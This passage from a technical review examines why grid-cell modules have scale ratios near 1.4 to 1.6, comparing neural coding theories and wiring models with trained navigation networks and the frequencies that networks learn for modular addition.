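A mean ratio of about 1.4 to 1.6 is weaker evidence that the brain uses as few grid cells as possible, because another theory predicts a similar ratio. *Connecting multiple spatial scales to decode the population activity of grid cells* (Stemmler, Mathis and Herz, 2015) derives a ratio of about 3/2 from the need to avoid large errors, without minimising the number of neurons.

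Their decoder reads position much as a person reads a clock. The module with the longest period gives a rough position, as the hour hand gives a rough time, and each module with a shorter period refines it. The first module's largest possible error is half its period, λ/2. A second module, with a period shorter by a factor s, changes the log probability of that error by an amount proportional to cos(πs). If s is 2, the cosine is 1, and the second module supports the wrong position as strongly as the true one because the two are exactly one of its periods apart. If s is 3/2, the cosine is 0, and the second module doesn't raise the risk of the error. Between 1 and 3/2 the cosine is negative, which makes the error less likely, but a smaller ratio also gives a smaller gain in precision. So 3/2 is the largest ratio below 2 that adds no risk, whatever the number of cells or their firing rates.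 Applying the same rule to each successive pair of modules gives a constant ratio.

The predicted ratio of 3/2 lies between the means of 1.42 and 1.56, so the averages can't distinguish this theory from the economy argument. Stemmler and colleagues also predict that losing a module of intermediate period would cause large errors in position, but the same is true of most hierarchical codes, including the one Wei and colleagues propose.

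Mosheiff and colleagues, in *An efficient coding theory for a dynamic trajectory predicts non-uniform allocation*, keep the economy argument but let the animal move while its brain reads the code. As a rat walks, its phase within a long period changes slowly, so a decoder can average over more time and needs fewer cells. To give every module the same precision relative to its period λ, the number of cells n has to follow

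$$n \propto \frac{1}{\lambda^2}$$

In the optimal code, each module has twice as many cells as the one with the next longer period, so the module with the shortest period has about half of all the cells. Doubling n requires dividing λ by √2, so the ratio approaches 1.41 among the shorter periods. The ratio may drift among the longer periods, which would make the series only approximately geometric.

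This agrees with the average of 1.42. It also accounts for why Stensola and colleagues recorded far fewer cells with long periods than with short ones, which equal modules would not explain. Electrode placement could account for some of this difference, since the longest periods occur in the part of the entorhinal cortex that is hardest to reach. The difference also makes any theory of the ratios harder to test, because the longest period in an animal is usually estimated from the fewest cells.

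### Codes that tolerate almost any spacing

The residue codes that Fiete and colleagues proposed can use a geometric progression of grid scales but don't need one. The scales do need to keep the modules' phases from all lining up again within too short a distance.

Vágó and Ujfalussy show that a grid code with only two modules is very sensitive to the ratio of their periods. Periods of 1 and 1.5 line up again at a distance of 3, so a ratio of 3/2, which Stemmler and colleagues recommend for a hierarchical code, is among the worst for two modules. The best is the golden ratio, about 1.618, because fractions made of small whole numbers approximate it poorly. But ratios very close to the golden ratio can be nearly useless over long distances, and it seems unlikely that a brain could tune itself that finely.

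Adding a third module changes the answer. With periods of 1, 1.618 and 2.618, each the golden ratio times the one before, the lowest frequency is exactly the difference between the other two. Wherever two of the modules line up, so does the third, and by a distance of 8 all three nearly coincide. Periods that are successive powers of the cube root of 2, a ratio of about 1.26, avoid this. Vágó and Ujfalussy find that a geometric progression can reach nearly the best possible range if its ratio is a suitable irrational number. A constant ratio in the brain would therefore not prove that the code is hierarchical.

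With enough noisy modules, the periods don't need fine tuning, which is why random periods can do so well. Towse and colleagues had found something similar in simulations with eight modules, the smallest with a period of 25 cm. They compared a geometric progression with a ratio of 1.4 to 1,000 random sets of periods that had the same longest and shortest values. On an 18 m track, with 100 cells per module, the progression gave smaller errors than about 85 per cent of the random sets, but roughly one random set in seven did better.

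The same geometric system worked on tracks of up to 500 m, nearly 200 times its longest period of 264 cm. But performance dropped sharply when Towse and colleagues gave each module its own error about the animal's position, on top of the noise in the firing of single cells. The long range of a residue code therefore depends on agreement between all the modules. A hierarchical code needs less agreement because its range is no longer than its longest period.

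If so many sets of periods work almost equally well, the need to decode position can't fully explain a regular pattern in the brain. The pattern could come from how the modules form.

### Constant on average, from wiring alone

In the leading model of grid cells, the continuous attractor network, neurons on a sheet inhibit one another at a certain distance. Activity settles into a triangular pattern of bumps, and the inhibition distance sets the pattern's period. Kang and Balasubramanian represented successive parts of the entorhinal cortex with a row of twelve such sheets, increasing the inhibition distance gradually from one to the next. The period also increased gradually, so no modules formed.

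Modules appeared when each sheet excited the matching positions in the neighbour with the shorter inhibition distance. This excitation pushes the two sheets towards the same pattern, so the period stays the same across several sheets while the inhibition distance changes. Eventually the mismatch between the period and the inhibition distance becomes too great, and the pattern jumps to another lattice, usually one that shares many points with the old one. In the standard simulations, the new lattice had a ratio of 1.74 to the old one and was turned by about 30 degrees. These values follow from geometry, because the points of a triangular lattice can all belong to a finer one turned by 30 degrees only if the ratio is √3, or about 1.73.

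Wider excitatory connections and a shallower gradient gave looser fits between the lattices, with ratios of 1.39 ± 0.10 and rotations of about 7 degrees. To imitate differences between animals, Kang and Balasubramanian pooled simulations with various settings. Over 51 pairs of modules, the ratios varied considerably, but their mean was 1.52 for the shorter-period pair in each simulation and 1.53 for the longer-period pair. Individual ratios in the brain data similarly scatter around a steady average. The simulated means depend on which settings are pooled, so their closeness to the measured means is less impressive than their consistency across the two pairs.

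This model doesn't include the number of neurons or how well they could be decoded. Its wiring would give roughly constant ratios whether or not they saved neurons, as would the chemical gradient that Wei and colleagues suggested. The two theories are compatible, and Balasubramanian co-authored both.

### Peak selection

Khona and colleagues propose a different wiring scheme, which they call peak selection. It predicts that the ratios are not constant even on average. In this scheme, a strip of neurons along the entorhinal cortex has two kinds of short-range connection. The width of the first kind changes smoothly along the strip. The second kind is somewhat wider and has the same width everywhere.

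At each point on the strip, the network amplifies the wave that its connections favour most. The changing connections favour a broad band of frequencies, which slides smoothly upward as one moves along the strip. The fixed connections favour a row of narrow, evenly spaced frequencies, like the teeth of a comb. With both at work, the favoured wave sits at one tooth and stays there while the broad band slides past, until the next tooth becomes the stronger and the period jumps. Every tooth that the band passes over in this way becomes a module. The periods are

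$$\lambda_m = \frac{c}{m + \varphi/2\pi}, \qquad \frac{\lambda_m}{\lambda_{m+1}} = \frac{m+1+\varphi/2\pi}{m+\varphi/2\pi}$$

Here m is a whole number that rises by one from each module to the next, c is a length that depends on the width of the fixed connections, and φ depends on their shape. If φ is zero, the periods form a harmonic series, c divided by successive whole numbers, and the ratios are (m + 1)/m, or 2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on. These ratios don't depend on c, the size of the cortex or exactly how the connections change along it. Khona adds in MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* that there may be no gene or cell property that jumps where the period jumps.

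The prediction has a remarkable success in one of Stensola and colleagues' rats, number 14257. Its four modules had periods of 98.4, 65.0, 48.4 and 38.8 cm, which gives ratios of 1.514, 1.343 and 1.247. The theory's 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4 are within 1 per cent of each. Put another way, multiplying the periods by 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives 196.8, 195.0, 193.6 and 194.0 cm, so all four are close to whole fractions of a single length of about 195 cm. A geometric progression does much worse, even with the ratio that fits best:

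| Periods (cm) | Longest | Second | Third | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 98.4 | 65.0 | 48.4 | 38.8 |
| 195 cm divided by 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 97.5 | 65.0 | 48.8 | 39.0 |
| Constant ratio of 1.36 | 93.5 | 68.7 | 50.5 | 37.1 |

The periods predicted by a constant ratio are each off by 4 to 6 per cent, and the errors are systematic, with predictions too short at both ends and too long in the middle. Khona and colleagues chose the best-fitting value of φ, but adjusting a single number can't usually make three ratios fit this closely.

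### How much can one rat decide?

The other two rats with four modules don't repeat the success.

| Rat | Ratio of longest pair | Middle pair | Shortest pair | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14257 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| 15708 | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| 14147 | 1.27 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

Peak selection requires the ratios to fall from the longest pair of scales to the shortest, but in rats 15708 and 14147 the longest pair has the smallest of the three ratios. Khona and colleagues match the other two ratios to 3/2 and 4/3, which fit within 5 per cent, but the ratio for the longest pair should then be close to 2. Even after adjusting φ, they predict 1.90 and 1.83 for that pair, and the measured ratios, 1.31 and 1.27, are about 30 per cent lower. A constant ratio of 1.37 is within 9 per cent of every measured ratio in both animals.

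Khona and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. Their formula is an approximation that is least accurate for the longest period, and the module with that period is also the most sensitive to noise in the connections and to the value of φ. The fixed connections might also have a second, longer scale. These explanations are all possible, but they make the longest pair a poor test of the theory whether it fits or not. They also note that few cells came from the longest-period module in two of the rats. One of these is 14257, the rat that fits so well, so its ratio of 1.514 has the same weakness as the ratios they set aside.

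A skipped module wouldn't explain these ratios, since missing one makes a ratio larger and these are too small. The theory also handles the ratio of 2 somewhat inconsistently. Khona and colleagues leave it out of the average they compare with the 1.42 in the data, because experiments don't show it, and get 1.37. But they need it to fit the two difficult rats.

The data from all three animals are easier to reconcile with a constant ratio, partly because that theory makes looser predictions. Wei and colleagues expected modest variation within and between animals from the start, and the ratios in rat 14257 differ from their average by at most 11 per cent, which is no more than the usual scatter in the larger data set. In the winner-take-all model, harmonic ratios of 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4 require only about 1 per cent more neurons than three equal ratios that cover the same span, so a rat with harmonic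 periods would be strong evidence about wiring but almost no evidence against efficiency.

The last column of the table is the most regular. In each rat, the period shrinks by a factor of between 2.54 and 2.57 over three steps, although the individual steps differ by up to a fifth. With only three animals, this could be chance. It could also be a side effect of selecting rats in which four modules fitted within reach of the electrodes, which would favour small ratios. For now, "constant on average" describes the recordings better than either a strict geometric progression or a harmonic series.

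Silencing part of the grid system could distinguish the two wiring models without precise measurements of the ratios. When Kang and Balasubramanian switched off one of the twelve sheets in their model, the sheets with shorter periods lost the pattern that had kept their periods fixed, and all of them changed to a new period. In Khona and colleagues' model, silencing a whole module leaves the periods of the others unchanged.

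## What grid scales appear in networks trained to navigate?

Recordings from rats rarely include more than three modules, too few to show how the periods are spaced. Artificial networks don't have that limitation, because researchers can read every unit and retrain the network with more units or in a larger room. Since 2018, several teams have trained networks to track position, and some units have developed triangular lattices. A few of these networks have scale ratios close to those in rats, but their designers had fixed part of the structure before training.

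### Learning to track position

Path integration is the ability to track position by adding up one's own movements. An animal that uses it can walk 3 m north and 4 m east, then walk 5 m straight home without seeing a landmark. Grid cells seem to matter for path integration. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which removing one type of receptor from the region around the hippocampus disrupted the grid cells of mice but left other position-sensitive cells intact. The mice became worse at tasks that depend on path integration.

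A network that integrates its path has to remember where it was a moment ago. A recurrent network does this by feeding the activity of its units back in at the next time step. In the simplest version,

$$g_{t+1} = f\left(W g_t + U a_t + b\right)$$

where g is the list of unit activities, a is the velocity, and f is a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights W and U and the offsets b.

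*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) describes the usual procedure for training a network to navigate. A program simulates an animal wandering around a box 2.2 m on a side. The network receives the starting position and then only the velocities, and must output the position at every step. The training algorithm compares the outputs with the true positions and traces the errors back through the earlier steps to adjust the weights.

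The designer chooses the format of the network's output, called the readout, which can be a pair of coordinates or the activity of a set of simulated place cells. A simulated place cell usually responds as a Gaussian, a single bump centred on one spot. Some designers instead use a difference of Gaussians, which subtracts a wider bump from the first and leaves a peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition.

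Once the network is trained, the researchers map each unit's average activity over the floor and compute a grid score, which measures how well the map matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees. A map without a grid can also produce a high score, for example if it shows a triangular blob that never repeats.

### The first grids

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), Cueva and Wei trained networks to output position as coordinates. According to Dorrell and Whittington, some units developed lattices and others stripes, but the lattices were often square. The units could also take negative values, which firing rates can't. Dorrell and Whittington don't count these networks among the few models that produced several modules on their own.

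In the same year, Banino and colleagues trained a much larger system with reinforcement learning and found grid-like units in one of its layers. They treated the periods, and the ratios between them, as results of the navigation task. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this, and the units may not have had periods at all. Sorscher and colleagues could not distinguish the units' hexagonal patterns from low-pass filtered noise. Such filtering removes the fine detail from random noise and leaves blobs of a typical size, separated by a distance that depends on the filter. A few of these blobs in a small box can look like part of a lattice. The patterns also disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues removed dropout, a training method that silences units at random.

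Sorscher and colleagues obtained clearer lattices in 2019 by changing the readout to a difference of Gaussians and preventing negative activity. But all the grid units had the same period, so they formed one module and there was no scale ratio to measure.

### Ratios near 1.5, in separate blocks

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells*, produced lattices with ordinary Gaussian place cells by adding a requirement now known as conformal isometry. It says that equal steps in space must produce equal steps in activity, whatever the direction. If v(x) is the list of activities at position x, then for small steps Δx,

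$$\lVert v(x+\Delta x) - v(x)\rVert = s\,\lVert \Delta x\rVert$$

where s is a scale factor. By Gao and colleagues' count, 73 per cent of their units qualified as grid cells, compared with 56 per cent for Sorscher's network and 25 per cent for Banino's. Without the isometry requirement, the hexagonal patterns did not form.

Their network had 192 units, which they divided in advance into 16 blocks of 12. Each block updated its own activity without input from the others. The periods of the trained units ranged from 0.21 to 0.49 m and clustered around three values, with ratios of about 1.52 and 1.51 between neighbouring values. Both ratios are close to optimal for the two decoders in the economy argument.

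The network did not develop several scales unless it was divided into blocks, but the grouping of periods into three clusters came from training. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) explains that a block's period depends on s. As the animal walks one period, the block's activity travels around a closed loop whose length is s times the period. If the loops in two blocks are the same size, the block with twice the s has half the period. Gao and colleagues required s to be the same in every direction but let training set its size, so the 16 blocks could have ended up with 16 different periods.

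Whether the ratio of 1.5 has anything to do with economy is less clear. The units had to add their lattices together to reproduce place fields with a standard deviation of 7 cm. Xu and colleagues point out that such a field contains a broad band of spatial frequencies, and that one lattice supplies only some of them. Blocks with other periods and orientations supply the rest. On this account, the shape of the place field influences the periods, and a different shape might lead to different ratios. The size of the room could matter too.

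The measurement is also fairly coarse, because Gao and colleagues divided their 1 m box into 2.5 cm squares, each about an eighth as wide as the shortest period. The largest of the three cluster centres must be 2.3 times the smallest, which is almost the full range of periods in the network. Either the outer clusters are very tight or their centres are only approximate.

Xu and colleagues built isometry into the network's update rule and again assigned units to modules in advance. They fitted the resulting periods with three clusters centred on 0.47, 0.77 and 1.01, and reported ratios of 1.37 and 1.31. The second ratio is correct, but 0.77 divided by 0.47 is 1.64, so one of the published figures must be wrong. A first centre of 0.56 would fit the stated ratio. Both 1.37 and 1.64 fall within the range of individual ratios in rats, but that range runs from 1.1 to 2.0, so a match is not strong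 evidence for any theory.

### How the readout sets the period

Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks in 2022 to test how readily path integration leads to grids, varying the architecture, readout, optimiser and random seed. Most of the networks learned to estimate their position to within 10 cm. Very few developed grids, even though a network counted as having them if just one unit had a high grid score. Computing limits kept the search close to settings that had already produced grids, so a broader search would probably have found grids in an even smaller share of networks.

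Networks with coordinates or Gaussian place cells as the readout did not develop grids. A difference-of-Gaussians readout produced them only when its two Gaussians had particular relative heights. Sorscher and colleagues had described Gaussians of equal height, but their code scaled each one separately. Schaeffer and colleagues got no lattices with equal heights. Among 1,086 further runs with heights in the range where theory allowed grids, only one did as well as the original code. Two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly.

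The readout also determines the period. Suppose the central bump has width σ_E, the inhibitory bump is s times as wide, and the central bump is a times as high. (This s is unrelated to the scale factor in the isometry condition.) Along one dimension, the Fourier transform of the difference peaks at a period of

$$\lambda = 2\pi\sigma_E\sqrt{\frac{s^2-1}{2\ln(s^3/a)}}$$

which follows from the expression that Schaeffer and colleagues give for the peak frequency. Training on this readout amplifies waves near the peak most strongly. For a fixed shape of place field, the period is proportional to σ_E, so a designer who makes the place cells 1.42 times as wide will get a period 1.42 times as long. The trained networks behaved much as this predicts. Their periods rose steadily with the width of the readout, and almost every network had only one module.

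Schaeffer and colleagues tried to get several modules by training networks with place cells of different widths. The widths ranged from 6 cm to 1 m and each cell had several fields, which is closer to how real place cells look. The networks still tracked their position well, but the grids vanished. The team also changed the width gradually from one network to the next and treated the resulting periods as if they were modules. The ratios between neighbouring periods were closer to 1 than to 1.4.

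Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Part of the dispute was about how finely the parameters must be tuned. Dorrell and Whittington don't think this is a fatal objection, because a brain could have the right parameters. They are more concerned about the shape of the readout, because real place cells resemble plain Gaussians more than differences of Gaussians, and many realistic alternatives don't produce grids in this framework. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded from further tests that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

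The dispute over tuning matters little for scale ratios. Sorscher's own theory also traces the period to the peak in the readout's frequencies, so on both sides' accounts the designer supplied the period.

The grid units may not do the path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies of standard recurrent networks in which cells with striped firing patterns did it instead, and the networks could track position without their grid cells. Chu and colleagues (2025) explained that such a network splits movement on the floor into two one-dimensional problems, each handled by a ring of striped cells, and then combines the stripes into a lattice because the readout favors a lattice. If so, the need to navigate would have little effect on the lattice's period.

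### Several modules without blocks

Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules, each with a shared lattice, emerged as the best solution. The first is their own. *Actionable Neural Representations* (Dorrell, Latham and colleagues, 2022) describes a mathematical search for the best code that satisfies a few conditions. The search did not use a simulated animal moving around, and the conditions did not include simulated place cells.

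One condition, which comes from path integration, is that each movement must have its own matrix that updates the activity correctly from any starting position. Dorrell and colleagues prove that every unit's activity must then be a constant plus a sum of sine and cosine waves, and that N units must together use fewer than N/2 frequencies.

Firing rates also have to be bounded and can't be negative, so a single sine wave won't work because it dips below zero. Adding constant firing would raise the wave, but would use up some of the limited activity without encoding position. Adding waves at two, three or more times the base frequency fills in the troughs with less activity and turns the wave into a row of sharp peaks. Since frequencies are scarce, units share them and differ only in phase, and the units that share a frequency form a module. Each module therefore contains its own harmonic series,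 and these harmonics could look like extra scales in a Fourier transform of the whole network.

The last ingredient is a loss, a penalty that training tries to minimise. For each pair of places, the penalty depends on the distance d between their activity patterns:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The parameter σ is the neural length scale, which Dorrell and colleagues compare to a noise level. The penalty is 0.61 when two patterns are σ apart, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ, so separating them further gains almost nothing. The best code therefore mainly separates pairs of places whose patterns are still similar. Many of these pairs are one lattice step apart in the first module, and a second module with a different period can separate them.

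If σ is very large, the penalty acts like a reward for the squared distance between activity patterns, which is greatest for places whose patterns are already far apart. Dorrell and Whittington report that losses of this kind favour a single module or place cells, and that the losses in earlier models, including Sorscher's, are all of this kind.

With the saturating penalty, a simulation by Dorrell and colleagues produced three modules. Their theory identifies ratios between periods to avoid, rather than one best ratio. Simple fractions such as 3/2 are poor choices because two modules related in this way fail to distinguish many of the same places. This contradicts Stemmler and colleagues, who recommended exactly 3/2 for their decoder. It is also hard to reconcile with the rat whose ratios were within 1 per cent of 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4.

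Different orientations can also keep two modules from repeating their activity at the same places. Dorrell and colleagues calculate that the best difference is between 3 and 8 degrees, and that 0 and 30 degrees are especially bad. (The standard version of Kang and Balasubramanian's wiring model produced a difference of about 30 degrees.) Since rotating a lattice can partly substitute for rescaling it, a theory that considers only periods may overstate the importance of their ratio.

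The shape of the room also affects the periods. In a square room with walls of length L, Dorrell and colleagues find that the best waves complete a whole number of cycles from wall to wall, which gives periods of L, L/2, L/3 and so on. This harmonic series does not depend on saving neurons. They report a sign of it in the recordings by Stensola and colleagues. When one side of a room shrank by a third, most lattices shrank with it, but those with a wave of period L/3 stayed the same, because that wave fits the shorter side exactly twice. Since L/2 and L/3 are in a ratio of 3/2, the room's shape can favour periods that the rest of the theory discourages.

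The second model is a trained network. Having criticised earlier designs, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, removed the position readout altogether. Their network has 128 units and receives only velocities, which determine the weights used at each step. The training data are walks of 60 steps, each repeated with its steps in a different order, so that many paths cross and all end in the same place. Four losses shape the activity:

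- Separation uses the same saturating penalty for places more than 5 cm apart.
- Path invariance pulls together the patterns for the same place reached by different routes.
- Capacity pulls all the patterns together, so that the places seen in training take up little of the space of possible patterns and leave room for others.
- Conformal isometry penalises differences in how far the activity moves for each centimetre travelled.

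Most units became periodic, and the example run had three modules. Several modules appeared throughout a search that varied the main settings by about half an order of magnitude. The training walks stayed within 1.2 m of their starting point, but the lattices continued with the same periods in boxes up to 4 m wide, so the walls of a training box can't have set the periods.

Removing the capacity loss left only one module. Removing the conformal isometry loss still left several, but their lattices were skewed towards squares. Reducing the neural length scale, σ, from its standard value of 0.4, in a space where two patterns can be at most 1.41 apart, turned the grid cells into something like place cells. In Wei and colleagues' argument, a code with noisier cells needs more neurons, but the best scale ratio stays the same. If σ stands for noise, its effect here is much larger, because it changes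 the kind of code.

Schaeffer and colleagues give no scale ratio for the three modules, and they say the causes of the number of modules, their periods and the ratios between them are still unknown. They did not design the losses to produce a geometric progression. The theory behind the losses treats the grid system as a residue code, in which similar periods are an advantage because every module then changes by a similar amount when the animal moves. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast this with ordinary number systems, where the steps between digits are large.

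### When neurons are scarce

In a January 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington compare the best codes under different conditions. When there are fewer neurons than places to distinguish, the best code depends on whether it must support path integration and whether the loss saturates.

| Loss | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding distance | Place cells | One grid module |
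| Saturates | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

When there are more neurons than places, the best code consists of place cells in all four cases. Grid modules therefore require a shortage of neurons in these models, which supports one part of the economy argument. But the calculation shows only that a shortage favours having several modules, not that it sets a constant ratio between their scales.

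Newer work has not filled this gap. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes a recurrent network that develops hexagonal patterns while learning to predict its own future sensory state. This is another way to produce the lattice, but it does not give a scale ratio. *The Metric Slingshot* (Li, 2026) derives a geometric progression with a ratio between 1.4 and 1.7 from the number of examples needed for learning, but that value depends heavily on Li's assumptions about the animal. If M modules form a geometric progression and the longest period is R times the shortest, the ratio between successive periods is the (M − 1)th root of R.

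Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 network would be good for testing the economy argument directly, because neither blocks nor place cells impose the network's periods. If the argument is right, a larger network trained to a higher resolution should add modules and keep roughly the same ratio between their scales. If the ratio instead changed with σ or with the weight given to each loss, those settings would explain the ratio better than a shortage of units would.

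## Which frequencies do networks learn for modular addition?

Designers influenced the periods of most navigation networks by supplying blocks or place cells, but training determines much more in modular addition. The inputs are symbols with no built-in order, and the training data are usually a random sample of all possible pairs of numbers. Networks still learn waves for this task, so their frequencies show what spacing training produces when designers don't suggest one.

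Addition modulo n gives the remainder when the sum is divided by n, as in clock arithmetic, where n = 12. Researchers usually pick a prime modulus, train a network on some of the n² possible input pairs and test it on the rest. Many networks learn the training pairs quickly, fail on the test pairs for thousands of steps, and then abruptly improve on them. Researchers began examining the internal workings of these networks to explain this delayed improvement, known as grokking.

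### Adding angles

On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. Since a full turn leads back to the same position, adding the angles gives the sum modulo 12.

The same method works at any whole-number frequency k. A network can place the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/n, so that the numbers from 0 to n − 1 go round the circle k times. Since the network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, it has to multiply in order to add angles:

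$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues found these steps in a one-layer transformer, a small network of the type used in language models, which they trained on addition modulo 113. The embeddings supply the sines and cosines, the attention module and multilayer perceptron form the products, and the last set of weights produces the scores. Five frequencies account for 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. Removing any one of them greatly increased the network's loss, while removing everything except these five reduced it by 70 per cent.

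*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut that some networks use, usually called the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies at half the summed angle, but it shrinks to zero when the points are on opposite sides of the circle. In the simpler networks that He and colleagues studied, each neuron's signal shrinks in the same way, by a factor of cos²(w(a − b)/2). A pair of numbers that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually closer together at another, so a network with several frequencies still gets a usable signal.

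### Why several frequencies?

A network that uses only one frequency has trouble separating the right answer from some wrong ones, even if it adds angles perfectly. At frequency 14 with a modulus of 113, a step of 8 numbers covers 112/113 of a full turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores almost as high as the right one. Nanda and colleagues use this case to explain why their network combined frequencies. The table gives the score at each of the network's five frequencies and the sum of those scores with equal weights.

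| Distance from right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Frequency 35 rules out the answer 8 away, and frequency 52 counts against the one 16 away. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56 for frequency 52 at distance 16, but the formula gives −0.65.) No wrong answer scores higher than 2.59, so the right one scores at least 2.41 higher than any other, and this gap is called the network's margin.

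Each of the five waves gives high scores to answers scattered over the whole range, and only the right answer scores high on all five. No wave gives a rough answer that the others refine, so in this respect the network resembles a residue code, like those some researchers propose for the brain, more than a hierarchical one.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how many circles a network needs by deleting all but a few. The network failed with one circle, still had considerable loss with two, and had close to zero loss with three. McCracken and colleagues did find networks that relied on a single frequency, but only rarely and at extreme training settings, and such networks have poor margins.

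### The frequencies in five networks

Nanda and colleagues trained the same architecture four more times with different random seeds. Each run used 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs, an embedding of 128 values per number and 512 neurons in the multilayer perceptron. Each period is 113 divided by the frequency.

| Run | Frequencies | Periods | Scale ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 8.07, 3.23, 2.76, 2.69, 2.17 | 2.50, 1.17, 1.02, 1.24 |
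| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 56.5, 12.6, 5.95, 3.65 | 4.50, 2.11, 1.63 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.83, 2.57, 2.13 | 1.10, 1.20 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 3.65, 2.51, 2.31, 2.17 | 1.45, 1.09, 1.06 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 6.65, 3.53, 2.69, 2.22 | 1.88, 1.31, 1.21 |

The ratios range from 1.02 to 4.50, and no run is close to a geometric progression, except perhaps seed 2, which has only two ratios to compare. The runs also learned mostly different frequencies. Three (31, 42 and 52) appear in two runs each, and the rest appear in only one. Yet all five networks solve the task almost perfectly, and each depends on its own few frequencies. In the four additional runs, removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

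*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for addition modulo 113 and extended the method to other mathematical groups, such as the ways of reordering a list. The set of waves, or their equivalents, also varied from run to run in this work.

### All the frequencies, or only a few

A modulus of n allows n/2 different frequencies, rounded down, because k and n − k describe the same circle traversed in opposite directions. A modulus of 113 therefore allows 56. The transformers learned between three and five frequencies, but other networks learn all the available ones.

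The difference depends partly on how the network receives its inputs. A one-hot input is a list of n values, all 0 except for a single 1 that marks the number. Transformers usually convert this list into a trainable embedding, while the simplest networks feed it straight into a layer of neurons. Gromov constructed a solution in 2023 for a one-layer network like this, in which every neuron uses one frequency and the neurons together cover all of them.

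In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani and colleagues proved that, for a prime modulus p, any such network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin for the size of its weights uses every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of more than two numbers. A trained network with 2,944 neurons that added four numbers modulo 47 covered all 23 frequencies almost uniformly.

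Trained networks with two inputs behave the same way. He and colleagues trained a network with 512 neurons on a modulus of 23, and all 11 frequencies appeared. They also built networks by hand to see what the full set achieves. When a network has every frequency in equal measure and evenly spread phases, the waves add up to a sharp spike at the right answer, plus two spikes half as high at 2a and 2b. Spreading just 128 neurons over more frequencies lowered the average loss in these networks from 1.64 for one frequency to 0.029 for four, and to less than a trillionth for all 11.

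In experiments with moduli from 59 to 66, McCracken and colleagues found that either a trainable embedding or a second layer of neurons was enough to reduce a network's frequencies from the full set to a handful. This explains why Nanda's transformers, which have trainable embeddings, used so few. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why this happens, and the theory of margins doesn't explain the drop, because that theory favours the full set.

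More circles survived training when Ding and colleagues widened the embedding from 16 to 128 values per number, and also when they increased the modulus.

### About log n frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues explain how networks can use a few frequencies instead of the full set by comparing them to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose the modulus is 91 (7 × 13), and the answer leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both among the numbers from 0 to 90.

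A prime modulus can't be split up like this, but a wave can group numbers in a similar way. With a modulus of 113, a wave of frequency 14 gives numbers 8 apart almost the same score, so it picks out a loose group made up of the right answer and the numbers 8, 16 or 24 away from it. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. A wave of another frequency picks out a different group, and the right answer is in both.

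Their Theorem 4.7 gives a number of frequencies that is enough. Choose m frequencies at random and add up their waves with equal weight, so that the right answer scores m. If

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm. For a modulus of 113, a probability of 0.9 and a margin of one tenth of the maximum score, the condition becomes

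$$m > \frac{9.45 + 3.22}{3.45 - 1} \approx 5.2$$

so six frequencies are enough. This is a guarantee for random choices and not a minimum. Nanda's main network has five frequencies and, with equal weights, a margin of nearly half the maximum score.

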